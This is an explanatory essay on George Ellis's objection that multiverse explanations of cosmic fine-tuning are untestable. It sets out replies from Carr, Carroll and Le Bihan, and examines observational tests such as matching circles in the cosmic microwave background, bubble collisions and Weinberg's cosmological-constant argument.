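# George Ellis's objection that multiverse explanations of cosmic fine-tuning cannot be tested

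## Fine-tuning, the multiverse and how Ellis describes it

In cosmology, a multiverse is a collection of universes, or of very large regions within one universe, whose physical constants may differ. Some physicists use the idea to explain fine-tuning, the finding that small changes in certain constants of nature, or in the conditions of the early universe, would apparently rule out life. If there are enough universes with varied enough constants, a few will permit life by chance, and any observers will live in one of those few. George Ellis, a cosmologist at the University of Cape Town, examined this explanation in "Multiverses: description, uniqueness and testing" (2007). He concluded that the idea has explanatory power, but that nobody has established or can establish scientifically that a multiverse exists, so belief in one rests on philosophy.

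Ellis's chapter in *Universe or Multiverse?* (2007) began as a talk at a meeting held in August 2001 at the astronomer Martin Rees's home in Cambridge. Carr's preface traces the book to that meeting and two later ones, at Stanford University in March 2003 and at Trinity College, Cambridge, in September 2005. In *Universe or multiverse?*, a magazine article setting out their disagreement, Carr and Ellis (2008) quote the physicist Frank Wilczek's recollection that the mood in 2001 was defensive and that by 2005 leading theorists had come to accept the multiverse idea. Opinion may have shifted back since. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025), the tenth paper in a series that tries to extract predictions from the multiverse, says the prevailing view among cosmologists is that the multiverse is untestable and so not science.

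### The numbers and the selection effect

Ellis takes his examples of fine-tuning from Rees, who lists six numbers that must lie in the right range if life is to exist. One of them, Q, measures how uneven the early universe was. Its density varied from place to place by about one part in 100,000. In *Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology*, Rees works out what would happen if Q were different. At one part in a million, galaxies would be small and form late, and would hold their gas so loosely that the debris of dead stars would escape. There might then be no second generation of stars, and so no planets. At more than about one part in a thousand, most matter would end up in vast black holes. Between these limits, Q could differ from its actual value and still allow life. Astronomers in a universe with Q ten times larger than ours might find their surroundings more interesting, with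 galaxy clusters thirty times as massive as any here.

Another of the six, N, is the ratio of the electrical force to the gravitational force between two protons, about 10^36. Stars are large and long-lived because gravity is so weak, but Rees remarks that gravity only has to be extremely weak, not set to an exact value. The strength of nuclear binding seems to need a more precise value. Fusing hydrogen into heavier nuclei releases about 0.007 of its mass as energy, and if nuclear forces were slightly stronger relative to electrical ones, protons would stick together in pairs and ordinary hydrogen would not exist.

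The degree of fine-tuning remains open to dispute. In *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, Adams (2019) estimates that the strong nuclear force could vary by roughly 10 percent if deuterium must stay bound and proton pairs must stay unbound. But he also examines stars in universes where one or the other condition fails, and finds viable universes over a range of values. He distinguishes this sensitive kind of tuning from a hierarchical kind, in which a number is merely far from its theoretically expected value. His example is the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, which is about 120 powers of ten below some expectations.

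The multiverse explanation relies on a selection effect, meaning that people can observe only conditions that allow them to exist. Ellis's *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"* (2011) traces the use of this idea in cosmology to Robert Dicke. Paul Dirac had noticed that some enormous numbers in physics roughly agree, one of them tied to the age of the universe, and had proposed that gravity changes over time so that they continue to agree. Dicke answered in 1961 that physicists can exist only during an era set by the lifetimes of stars, and that anyone alive then will find the agreement. Brandon Carter extended this reasoning from our place in time to the constants of physics. He argued that our existence lets us predict that the constants permit life, but explains why they do only if there is a "world ensemble" for the selection to work on,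 and he called invoking such an ensemble a last resort.

Ellis compares the multiverse explanation of fine-tuning to the explanation of why the Earth suits life. We aren't puzzled that the Earth has the right temperature and chemistry, because our galaxy holds hundreds of billions of other stars with planets. Star formation produces a great variety of planetary systems, a few of which will suit life, and we live in one of those. This explanation requires the other planetary systems to be real. Ellis likewise insists that the ensemble (his general word for any collection of universes or expanding regions) must actually exist, because a merely conceivable set of universes would explain nothing.

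Many physicists do not think the constants need such an explanation. For *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) polled 1,675 people through the American Physical Society's magazine. The most common answer, chosen by 26%, was that the constants are brute facts. The multiverse and intelligent design together drew 28.8%. The survey was open to anyone online, so the results reflect the views of those who chose to answer.

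### Where other universes would come from

The idea of a multiverse comes partly from work on inflation, not only from attempts to explain fine-tuning. Inflation is a hypothetical burst of accelerating expansion in the first instants of the universe, which would explain why the universe is so smooth. In some versions, called eternal inflation, the burst never stops everywhere at once. It ends in one patch after another, and each patch becomes an expanding region like ours, while the space between them keeps inflating and producing more patches.

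String theory, an unconfirmed attempt to unite gravity with quantum mechanics, would supply the variety. Its equations seem to allow something like 10^500 vacuum states, or stable configurations of empty space, each with its own particle masses and forces. Physicists call this collection the string landscape. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, describes how the landscape combines with eternal inflation. A bubble of one vacuum state can appear inside another by quantum tunnelling, the process by which a particle crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, and new constants then hold inside the bubble. Janssen thinks the evidence favours such a multiverse, but notes that no experiment has confirmed it or string theory. Ellis's 2011 note cautions that eternal inflation by itself produces many regions but needs further assumptions to make the constants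 vary between them, a point popular accounts tend to skip.

All these regions would lie beyond the visual horizon, the limit past which no light has had time to reach us since the early universe. This horizon is now about 46 billion light-years away, more than three times as far as it would be if space had not expanded while the light travelled.

The word "multiverse" covers several different proposals, which the physicist Max Tegmark sorted into four levels. Level I is more of our own universe beyond the horizon, with the same physics, and few people object to it. Level II contains other Big Bangs, possibly with different constants, and includes eternal inflation and the landscape. Level III consists of the branches in the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics. At Level IV, every mathematically possible universe exists.

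Ellis instead distinguishes proposals by whether their parts are connected. He calls the many regions of eternal inflation a multi-domain universe, because they belong to one spacetime and share a causal origin. He reserves "multiverse" for separate spacetimes with no causal link. Most authors use the word for both, so "disconnected multiverse" is a safer name for his strict sense. He also doubts that the strict sense is coherent, because if the separate universes all obey laws that a physicist can describe together, something must have produced the common pattern, and then they are not wholly unconnected. The chapter *Holistic Versus Fragmented Multiverses* (2025) makes a similar division and classes nearly all scientific proposals as holistic, meaning that a single underlying structure connects the universes.

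### Possible universes and actual ones

In much of his chapter, Ellis tries to set out what a complete description of an ensemble would contain. He starts with a space *M* of possible universes. He identifies each universe *m* in this space by a list of parameters that specify the strengths of the forces, the masses of the particles, the law of gravity, the kinds of matter and the geometry of space. The list should also include whatever determines whether chemistry, cells and consciousness can arise, though Ellis admits that nobody knows the sufficient conditions for those even under our own physics.

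*M* is only the set of possible universes. To specify which of them exist, Ellis adds a distribution function *f(m)*, which gives the number of times each possible universe actually occurs. *Multiverses and physical cosmology* (Ellis, Kirchner and Stoeger, 2003) gives the example of an ensemble with three copies of universe *m*₁, four copies of *m*₂ and no other universes. Then *f(m*₁*)* = 3, *f(m*₂*)* = 4, and the ensemble has seven members.

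Constants such as Q can vary continuously, and then one has to count the universes in each small range of values. That takes a measure π, a rule for the size of each small patch of *M*. It multiplies together the small increments in all the varying parameters, each with a weight. The count is

dN = *f(m)*π,

where dN is the number of universes whose parameters fall in the patch. Summing over all patches gives the size of the ensemble, if the sum is finite, which it often is not. For the average of some quantity *p* across the ensemble, Stoeger, Ellis and Kirchner, in *Multiverses and Cosmology*, divide the integral of *p f*π by the integral of *f*π.

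The share of universes that permit life depends heavily on the weights in π. Suppose that only Q varies, from 10^-8 to 1, that *f* is the same throughout, and that life needs a value between 10^-6 and 10^-3. If equal steps in Q get equal weight, about 0.1% of the universes permit life. If equal steps in the logarithm of Q get equal weight, the share is three powers of ten out of eight, or 37.5%. Ellis considers the right choice an open question, and infinite ensembles make it harder still (cosmologists call this the measure problem).

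Ellis thinks anyone who believes in a multiverse must explain what determines *M*, the range of possibilities, and *f*, the selection of possibilities that became real.

A popular reply is that everything that can happen does happen. This is circular as an account of *M*, because it assumes we know what can happen. Ellis asks whether the possibilities include universes with a different logic, or with the magic of the Harry Potter novels. Anyone who excludes these needs a principle that rules them out and a reason why the principle holds. The reply is also too weak to determine *f*. It requires only that *f(m)* is never zero, and infinitely many functions meet that condition. For example, every possible universe could exist once, or one could exist a trillion times and the rest once.

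The choice of *M* also affects how much there is to explain. Ellis and his co-authors credit the cosmologist Jean-Philippe Uzan with observing that the more possibilities one admits, the more finely tuned our universe looks, because it and its near neighbours fill a smaller fraction of the space. Most multiverse explanations vary the constants but keep the form of the laws fixed. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026) argues that this assumes a lot, because life places so many constraints on so few adjustable constants that, under generic laws, no setting of the constants would satisfy them all. If so, an ensemble in which only the constants differ already starts from very special laws.

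A physical theory could partly determine *f*. If inflation produces bubbles at calculable rates, we can work out how many of each kind to expect, and Ellis accepts this as a partly scientific answer. He then asks why that process operated rather than another, and holds that we can answer this only through philosophy. This step seems the weakest part of his argument, because a theory of a single universe also leaves open why its laws hold rather than others, and nobody calls it unscientific for that. The problem specific to the multiverse is more practical, since no one knows what *f* is. Adams, who is more sympathetic to the multiverse, says that the underlying probability distributions for the constants are also unknown.

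### Three possible universes

A toy example shows why it matters that *f* is unknown. Suppose *M* contains three possible universes, A, B and C, of which only B permits life. One ensemble might contain a hundred copies of each, while another contains three hundred copies of B and none of A or C.

Everyone in both the mixed ensemble and the B-only ensemble lives in a copy of B, and all their measurements agree. An inhabitant was certain to find herself in B on either hypothesis, so discovering this doesn't change the odds between the two. It would refute an ensemble containing only A and C, but that isn't one of the hypotheses being compared. She would also see the same thing if only a single copy of B existed.

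Yet only the mixed ensemble explains fine-tuning. It contains B because it contains every possibility, and the selection effect explains why we observe B. In the B-only ensemble, the mechanism that generates universes produces only the life-permitting kind, which moves the tuning from the universe to its source. Ellis himself points out that a mechanism might produce 10^100 copies of the region we inhabit and nothing else, and that nobody can exclude this case without some understanding of the mechanism.

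Ellis points out that many different ensembles of universes are possible. He concludes that if we cannot show which one exists, it is doubtful that we can show that any exists. This does not follow from the variety of possible ensembles alone. The weight of a sealed box, for example, can show that it contains coins without showing which coins. Ellis's argument also requires that we have no similar indirect evidence for other universes, and he bases that claim on the cosmic horizon.

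The example artificially allows only one kind of universe with life in it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, whose chapter precedes Ellis's in the same book, worried about this situation. If life needed constants almost identical to ours, observers would find those constants under nearly any theory, and physicists could no longer choose between theories. He thinks the real situation is better, because calculations of how galaxies form suggest that the constants could vary well outside the range that fits our measurements and still give plenty of galaxies.

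B can be split into two kinds, B1 and B2, both inhabited and easy to tell apart. One ensemble has 99 copies of B1 and one of B2, and another has one copy of B1 and 99 of B2. If every copy has the same population, an observer picked at random has a 1% chance of being in B2 in the first ensemble and a 99% chance in the second. Finding oneself in B2 would then favour the second ensemble by 99 to 1, but only if one reasons as if drawn at random from all observers. No observation made inside B2 can confirm this typicality assumption.

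## Whether universes that send no signal can be tested

In his chapter in Carr's book, Ellis argues that testing for an object requires a causal connection between it and an instrument, so that some property of the object affects the instrument's output. In a disconnected multiverse, nothing in another universe could affect an instrument in ours. Ellis concludes that the claim that such universes exist is metaphysical and can never become scientific. He does not object to metaphysics as such, and thinks a well-argued extension of tested physics may be worth having if its author clearly labels it as metaphysics.

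The regions of a multi-domain universe do share a causal past, so Ellis needs a further argument against them. He points out that they all lie beyond the visual horizon, and most also lie beyond the particle horizon, from beyond which no influence of any kind can yet have reached us. *Causal structures in inflation* (Ellis and Uzan, 2015) reviews these horizons and their limits on observation. Waiting will not help much, because the universe's expansion is accelerating and light from many galaxies, even within our own Big Bang, will never reach us.

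The remaining option is to derive the other regions from physics we already trust. Ellis accepts that this would be a reasonable argument if well-established laws made those regions more or less inevitable. Supporters of chaotic inflation, the version of eternal inflation he mainly discusses, say that they do. Ellis replies that the laws they rely on are not well established. Nobody has identified the inflaton, the field that supposedly drove inflation, or tested its potential, which gives the field's energy at each of its values. The theory also applies quantum field theory far outside the conditions in which anyone has checked it. In his 2008 exchange with Carr, Ellis complained that advocates describe a step from known physics to a multiverse, when they really go from known physics to hypothetical physics and then to a multiverse.

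Ellis therefore sets two requirements for a viable theory of an ensemble. Its proponents must credibly link known physics to the physics that generates the ensemble, and they must give at least indirect evidence that the proposed potential, or another principle, operated in the very early universe. In 2007 he judged that no multi-domain proposal had met either requirement. Carr partly agreed. He was impressed that the WMAP satellite's map of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, matched almost exactly the pattern inflation predicts. But he counted about 100 models of inflation and conceded that the evidence was weaker for the kind that would produce regions with different constants.

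### Extrapolating past the horizon

Martin Rees argued step by step for believing in regions beyond our horizon, which Ellis calls the slippery slope argument. We already believe in galaxies too faint for present telescopes. We also believe in galaxies just outside our visual horizon, because an observer in a distant galaxy would have her own horizon, which would overlap ours and include some galaxies we can't see. Rees then extended the belief to regions that share only a causal past with ours, and finally to wholly separate universes. At each step, expecting more galaxies seems reasonable.

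Ellis answers that the last two steps assume a continuity for which there is no evidence. He adds that the same reasoning would show that the universe is uniform everywhere, since the part we can see is nearly uniform and each step outward is small. An argument meant to support the multiverse would then rule out one of its main versions, chaotic inflation, in which conditions far enough away are very different.

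Carr replied in 2008 that inflation itself indicates where the uniformity ends. The density variations left over from the early universe seem to be slightly stronger on larger scales. If that trend continues, they eventually become too strong for a uniform model to work. Carr estimated that this happens at around 10^100 times the horizon distance, but the estimate depends heavily on how fast the variations grow. They are about 10^-5 at the horizon. By a rough calculation, if they grow as the distance raised to a power α, they reach 1 at 10^(5/α) horizon distances, which is 10^100 for α = 0.05 but 10^200 for α = 0.025. Astronomers can measure α only inside the horizon, and the estimate assumes that the trend holds over a hundred powers of ten. It also concerns density, and regions of very different density could still have the same constants.

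Carr's other reply is a stronger objection to the causal premise. Ellis accepts that there are galaxies just beyond the horizon, although no signal from them has reached us. He therefore can't dismiss a claim as unscientific merely because it concerns something unobservable. In his defence, Ellis argues that indirect evidence counts for nearly as much as direct evidence when every link in the chain is well understood, and that the links to other universes are not. He seems right about the links, but this defence gives up the strict requirement of a causal connection with the object itself.

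Many descriptions of eternal inflation invoke infinity, but Ellis follows the mathematician David Hilbert in holding that nothing infinite exists in physical reality. One of Ellis's arguments is that actual infinities lead to contradictions in set theory, such as Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. That argument is weak, because standard set theory avoids the paradox and still contains infinite sets. His observational argument is better. Nobody could finish counting an infinite number of galaxies, even if they were all visible, so no observation could establish that the number is infinite. Carr accepts Ellis's objection to physical infinities but notes that the anthropic explanation needs only a large number of universes. Ellis acknowledges that the objection also applies to a single universe that goes on forever, and he suspects that space is finite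 and closes up on itself.

### A universe small enough to see around

If space closes up on itself and is small enough, light has had time to travel all the way around it. We would then be seeing the whole universe, with parts of it visible in more than one direction. Ellis grants that discovering this would refute the usual multi-domain scenario, since there would be no room for other regions connected to ours. It would not refute a multiverse made of disconnected universes.

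Astronomers use the cosmic microwave background to test whether the universe closes on itself. Its light comes to us from a sphere centred on the Earth, whose radius is roughly the distance to the visual horizon. In such a universe, there are in effect copies of the Earth at other positions, each with its own sphere. If the nearest copy is less than one sphere diameter away, its sphere intersects ours in a circle. We would see that circle twice, in different parts of the sky, with matching patterns of warm and cool spots around it.

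The size of the circles depends on the distance to the copy. For a copy at distance L and a sphere of radius R, in flat space, the angular radius θ of the circles satisfies

cos θ = L/2R.

If R is 46 billion light-years, a copy 80 billion light-years away would produce circles about 30 degrees in radius. A copy 91 billion light-years away would produce circles of about 8 degrees, and one more than 92 billion light-years away would produce none.

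When Ellis wrote his chapter, there were hints of such a universe. The microwave background varied less than expected over the widest angles, and one group had tentatively identified matching circles. *Limited Impact of CMB B-mode Polarization on Constraints on Cosmic Topology* (2026) reports that later searches of data from WMAP and its successor, the Planck satellite, found no statistically significant pairs of matching circles. These results set a minimum size for the universe, but *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe* (2026) notes that they cannot exclude closed universes too large to produce such circles.

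The search has also excluded only some shapes and sizes of the universe and some positions of the observer within it, according to *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026), a review of three decades of work. Flat space alone can be connected in 18 ways. Some of these would leave faint statistical correlations in the microwave background even if the universe were larger than the part we can see, and planned instruments such as the LiteBIRD satellite could look for these correlations.

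The multi-domain scenario has survived a test that could have refuted it, but this gives it little support, because a single very large universe would have passed too. In 2008, Ellis likewise called the absence of circles a necessary but not sufficient condition for a multiverse. He also rejected some advocates' proposal that measuring positive spatial curvature would rule out chaotic inflation. His reasons were that some theorists had suggested inflation could produce positively curved regions, and that we might live in a dense region of a negatively curved universe.

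### Collisions with other bubbles

Eternal inflation might also leave a visible trace. Bubbles grow at nearly the speed of light, so a second bubble that formed close enough to ours would collide with it. We would never see the other bubble's interior, but the collision would disturb part of our own. Cai, Zhang and Guan (2025), in *Eternal inflation bubble collision signature on CMB remote dipole and quadrupole fields*, describe the disturbance as zero on one side of a nearly flat boundary and growing as *Ad + Bd*² on the other, where *d* is the distance from the boundary and *A* and *B* depend on the physics of inflation. The boundary would mark out a circular patch on the sky where it cuts through the sphere from which the microwave background comes.

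The equations governing a collision are too complicated to solve by hand, so calculating its effects requires computer simulations. *Cosmology using numerical relativity* (2024) describes simulations in which collisions could disrupt inflation altogether in small-field models, where the inflaton changes little during inflation. Inflation was more robust in large-field models. If a collision stops inflation in a region, that region may never produce the galaxies an observer needs.

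Cosmologists have searched the microwave background for such patches, and Cai and colleagues still describe collisions as observationally unconfirmed. How much the lack of a confirmed collision counts against eternal inflation depends on how often bubbles form. If one version of the theory predicts an average of three detectable collisions on a sky like ours, and collisions occur independently, the chance of seeing none is about 5%, so a thorough search that finds nothing is fairly strong evidence against that version. If the predicted average is 0.01, the chance of seeing none is 99%, and the same result is almost no evidence. In *Holistic Versus Fragmented Multiverses*, the philosopher Baptiste Le Bihan goes too far in holding that the absence of a trace is no evidence at all against eternal inflation, since this is true only of versions in which collisions are rare.

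Future searches could be more sensitive. Cosmologists have only one microwave sky to study, which limits what they can learn from its largest features. But distant electrons scatter the microwave background towards us, and the scattered light carries information about how the sky looks from there. Cai and colleagues forecast that astronomers could use this light to tighten the limits on collisions about tenfold, by combining a next-generation microwave experiment with a large galaxy survey. The improvement relies on a faint polarisation signal that astronomers have not yet detected.

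A collision would fully satisfy Ellis's causal premise, because something outside our bubble would have affected an instrument inside it. Ellis says in his chapter that there can be no direct evidence of other regions, and he leaves collisions out of his discussion of testing. Le Bihan gives another example, Roger Penrose's cyclic cosmology, in which each universe follows an earlier one. Black holes in the previous universe would leave rings and bright spots in our microwave background. Researchers have looked for both and disagree about what the data show.

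### Inferring what nobody can observe

If no collision ever turns up, the case for other universes has to rest on theories that we can test in other ways. Carr argued in 2008 that science already accepts such indirect tests. Physicists study quarks and the insides of black holes, though we cannot see the former or probe the latter, because he thinks it is enough to test some of a theory's predictions. In a 2017 letter to the journal Inference, the physicist Daniel Harlow also used quarks to argue that Ellis's demand for direct tests is naive. Harlow asks instead that a theory predict more observations than it has parameters.

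Quarks are a poor counterexample to the causal premise. They affect the outcome of particle collisions, which is how physicists infer that they exist, and Ellis has always allowed indirect causal connections. Black holes are a better counterexample. No signal comes out of a black hole, but we accept what general relativity implies about the interior because the theory has passed many tests outside. Don Page, a physicist at the University of Alberta, argues in his chapter of Carr's book that we can't test predictions about unobservable things, but we can test a theory that uses them to predict what we observe. If the simplest and most predictive theory involved a multiverse, its success would be a reason to believe in the multiverse. Similarly, *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) treats the multiverse as one prediction of theories that are themselves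 falsifiable.

Ellis replied in 2008 with an analogy. Suppose he claims that shy leopards live in the Scottish mountains, where nobody ever sees them, and offers as proof that sheep disappear every year. His claim does predict missing sheep, but so do many other explanations. He concluded that a successful prediction can be conclusive only if no other explanation is possible. That is true of conclusive proof, but few scientific theories could meet that standard. The analogy is persuasive because we know of more ordinary reasons sheep disappear.

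In his 2011 Scientific American article *Does the Multiverse Really Exist?*, Ellis presents the visual horizon as the basic problem for every multiverse proposal. In a passage that Le Bihan quotes, he also allows that we can treat an unobservable thing as verified if it is absolutely essential to explaining things we have verified. He challenges multiverse advocates to show that other universes meet this standard. Le Bihan objects that even atoms would have failed it. A stubborn physicist could have treated the gas laws, diffusion and the jittering of pollen-sized particles in water as unrelated facts. Scientists accepted atoms because the alternative, though possible, was contrived.

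Le Bihan distinguishes two kinds of trace. A causal trace, such as a bubble collision, comes from a physical interaction. In the other kind, which he calls grounding, a feature of our universe depends on the larger structure and would have been different if that structure had been, even though no signal passes between universes. For example, suppose cosmologists establish that inflation happened, and then show that the kind that happened here almost certainly continues forever elsewhere. The evidence for inflation in our region would then also be evidence for other regions.

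This is very close to the route that Ellis left open, which also requires a secure link to known physics and evidence that the right kind of inflation occurred. Le Bihan agrees with him that evidence cannot test a multiverse with no unifying structure. They differ mostly on how likely the approach is to succeed, and physicists have not settled the matter. Many regard eternal inflation as the natural result of adding quantum fluctuations to inflation, but Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb deny that the models that fit current data naturally lead to it. Until this is settled, the reply shows how a multiverse could become testable without a signal, but doesn't provide a test.

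### The argument over the word "science"

Other replies concern what counts as science, without disputing the causal premise. Carr recalls that the philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1842 that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Spectroscopy, which identifies elements from the colours of light they absorb, soon proved him wrong. Stars differ from universes that send no signal, however, because starlight was already reaching Comte and he lacked only a way to analyse it. Carr concedes that we will never see other universes. His better historical point is that scientists once considered experiments essential, a rule that would have excluded astronomy.

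The physicist Sean Carroll gives a more systematic reply in *Beyond Falsifiability* (2018). The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could prove it false. Carroll thinks this runs together several different situations, and separates five levels of falsifiability:

| Level | Possible tests | Carroll's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No conceivable observation would conflict with the theory | Freud's psychoanalysis, as Popper saw it |
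| 2 | We can imagine a test but can never carry it out | The multiverse in general |
| 3 | The laws of physics allow a test, but it is hopelessly impractical | A theory that needs a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy |
| 4 | We can test the theory for some values of its parameters | Dark energy that changes slowly over time |
| 5 | We can carry out a decisive test | General relativity, which requires large masses to bend light |

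Carroll thinks the important distinction is between level 1 theories, which make no definite claims about the world, and theories at all other levels, which might be true. He puts eternal inflation with bubble collisions at level 4, because it predicts visible patches if bubbles form quickly but not if they form slowly. He thinks it would be strange for the same theory to count as science at one rate and philosophy at another.

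Later in *Beyond Falsifiability*, Carroll says that scientists have to take a hypothesis seriously if it might be true and if its truth affects how we understand what we observe. The multiverse meets both conditions. If the cosmological constant varies from region to region, for example, physicists who look for a formula that fixes its value are probably wasting their time. This is a good reason to work on the multiverse, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Ellis agrees that a multiverse may exist, and he could accept that it meets both conditions without changing his conclusion.

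Ellis cares about what is called science because he fears that if physicists relax the demand for tests, astrologers will claim to be scientists too, as he warned in 2008. Carr called the comparison unfair and said that the real question is how much falsifiability to require. The comparison does seem weak, since astrologers make claims about people's lives that anyone can check, and their definite predictions have failed. Ellis has nevertheless continued to argue his case, publishing an appeal in *Nature* in 2014 with the astrophysicist Joseph Silk, "Defend the integrity of physics". In a 2019 chapter on confirming theories, he distinguished nine kinds of multiverse, beginning with undetectable parts of our own universe.

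Ellis doesn't think a sharp line separates cosmology from philosophy. In *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* (Ellis 2008), he says that philosophical choices inevitably shape cosmological theory, because there is only one universe to study and nobody can rerun its beginning. Carroll admits that indirect evidence may never settle whether a multiverse exists. He can imagine a century of great progress on quantum gravity and inflation still leaving the probability of a multiverse between 0.2 and 0.8.

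## Whether the cosmological constant is evidence for other universes

The best-known attempt at an indirect test of the multiverse uses the cosmological constant, Λ. In 1987, the physicist Steven Weinberg argued that if Λ varies between universes, observers should expect a value small enough for galaxies to form, but probably not zero. At the time, many physicists hoped to find a mechanism that made Λ exactly zero. In 1998, astronomers studying distant exploding stars discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and the simplest explanation is a small positive Λ. Carr said in 2008 that the argument from Λ had attracted many physicists to the multiverse.

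### Weinberg's prediction

The cosmological constant, Λ, is puzzling because quantum physics suggests that it should be far larger than observed. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser, 2024) explains that if Λ is the energy of the quantum vacuum, it should grow as the fourth power of the mass of the particles involved. For the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, this gives a value more than 50 powers of ten too large. Extending the estimate to the energies at which quantum gravity matters gives a value about 120 powers of ten too large.

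Life could not exist if the cosmological constant, Λ, were too large in either direction. A large positive Λ would make the expansion accelerate early and spread matter out before gravity could gather it into galaxies, and a large negative one would make the universe collapse quickly. Observers should therefore find Λ within some limits, whatever its value elsewhere.

Weinberg also predicted that Λ should not be far below the limit. If every value between zero and the limit is equally common, only 1% of these universes have a Λ less than a hundredth of the limit. An observer who found a value a billion times smaller than the limit would have good reason to doubt the multiverse explanation. Ellis calls this the speciality argument, because it implies that our universe should be no more special than our existence requires.

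In his chapter in Carr's book, Ellis discusses a more detailed version, which uses the formula

dP = P\*(ρ) N(ρ) dρ.

Here ρ is the energy density of empty space, which is proportional to Λ. P\*(ρ)dρ is the share of universes in which this density lies between ρ and ρ + dρ, whether or not they contain life. It has the same role as *f(m)*π in Ellis's description of ensembles. N(ρ) is the fraction of ordinary matter that ends up in galaxies, used as a proxy for the number of observers. Once rescaled so that the total is 1, dP is the probability that a randomly chosen observer measures a density in that range.

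Nobody knows P\*, but Weinberg took it to be flat, meaning the same for all values of ρ that allow galaxies, because these values occupy a tiny part of the full range. A smooth curve that extends to values 10^120 times ours will hardly change across that part, and there is no obvious reason for it to have a spike at zero. Ellis accepts this assumption, but it would fail if the underlying theory made each power of ten in ρ equally common. Nearly all habitable universes would then have a Λ far below the limit, and Weinberg's prediction would be wrong.

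*Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* (Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, 1997) applied this reasoning a year before the discovery that cosmic expansion is accelerating. Ellis reports the result as 5% to 12% of universes having a smaller Λ than ours. Since the formula weights universes by their galaxies, the figure is actually the share of observers who would measure a smaller Λ. Our value would be low, but not surprisingly so.

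Ellis objects that a flat distribution gives no reason for values to cluster near the limit. That is true, but the prediction doesn't depend on clustering. Very small values are unlikely because they occupy so little of the range.

### What newer calculations say

Later work has made the observed value of Λ look less typical. *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant* (Barnes, Elahi and colleagues, 2018) simulated universes with Λ ranging from zero to 300 times its actual value. Star formation in our universe peaked about 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, before the universe's expansion began to accelerate, so even a tenfold increase in Λ made little difference to star formation. The paper concluded that the effect of Λ on galaxies does not seem sharp enough to explain the observed value by itself.

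*Do anthropic arguments really work?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of star formation. In the model, star formation is most efficient overall at our Λ, but the probability of producing observers peaks at 400 to 500 times that value.

Sorini and colleagues then extended this kind of model to values of Λ up to 100,000 times ours. The fraction of ordinary matter that ever turns into stars peaks at about 27%, when Λ is between 0.01 and 1 times ours. It falls below 5% only when Λ is more than 100 times ours. If P\* is flat and the number of observers is proportional to this fraction, the median observer measures a Λ 539 times ours. Only 0.5% of observers measure a value no higher than ours.

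This is true even though our Λ is nearly ideal for making stars, because with a flat P\*, for each universe with Λ between zero and our value, there are 99 with Λ between one and 100 times our value. Even if those 99 turned only 5% of their matter into stars, together they would contain about 18 times as many stars as the one universe that turned 27% of its matter into stars. Universes with still larger values of Λ add more stars.

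The simplest version of Weinberg's argument is therefore doubtful. Sorini and colleagues conclude that either anthropic reasoning is invalid here or other constants must vary along with Λ. They did not consider negative values of Λ, and they assumed that the number of observers is proportional to the number of stars. Letting other constants vary might not help, since Ellis had warned that this could reduce the probability to 0.01% or even 0.0001%.

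Ellis has also used Λ against the string theory multiverse. Ellis and Smolin (2009) argued that, on the evidence then available, string theory allowed infinitely many suitable vacuum states with negative Λ but only finitely many with positive Λ. Anyone reasoning anthropically should then expect a negative Λ, but the observed value is positive. This argument is in tension with Ellis's claim that the multiverse makes no testable predictions, though he accepts that specific proposals can fail tests of consistency.

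All these calculations treat dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, as constant. The DESI galaxy survey reported hints in 2024 and 2025 that it is weakening over time. If it is, Λ could be zero, with something else driving the acceleration. Physicists could then hope again to find a mechanism that makes Λ zero, and Weinberg's argument would lose much of the support it gained in 1998. This would not refute the multiverse, since the properties of a changing dark energy might also vary between universes. Fine-tuning would also remain because, as Sorini and colleagues point out, such theories need some other finely tuned number in place of Λ.

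### Whether the argument is circular

Ellis's main objection is that these statistics apply only if a multiverse exists. If there is just one universe, a probability distribution over universes has no meaning. He wrote in 2008 that the calculation assumes that a multiverse exists, and so can only check whether a multiverse is consistent with the value of Λ we observe.

Carroll's *Beyond Falsifiability* suggests a reply. It compares four explanations of Λ: a mechanism that makes it zero, a mechanism that gives it a small non-zero value, pure chance in a single universe, and a multiverse. Each has a prior probability, which is how plausible it seemed before 1998, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed Λ if the explanation is true. By Bayes's theorem, the updated probability of each explanation is proportional to its prior times its likelihood.

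The numbers in this example are invented, but their order follows Carroll's ranking of the likelihoods. The example leaves out pure chance, which he says has very little support among physicists.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Updated probability | Updated probability if the multiverse's likelihood is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanism makes Λ zero | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A mechanism makes Λ small | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
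| Multiverse | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

In the main case, the products of prior and likelihood are 0, 0.02 and 0.06, which add up to 0.08. The multiverse's product is 0.06, so its probability is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. If the multiverse's likelihood is only 0.01, its product is 0.002 and the total is 0.022, so its probability falls to about 0.09.

The example shows that the argument isn't circular. To find the multiverse's likelihood, we temporarily suppose that a multiverse exists, but every test of a hypothesis works this way. A jury can ask how likely the fingerprints would be if the defendant were guilty without assuming that he is. The multiverse's probability started at 0.2, and the observation could raise or lower it.

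Still, much of the increase comes from ruling out the most popular alternative. If the multiverse had the same likelihood as the small-value mechanism, 0.1, both would end up with a probability of 0.5. An explanation nobody has thought of yet would benefit in the same way, and Carroll accepts that a full comparison must allow for one.

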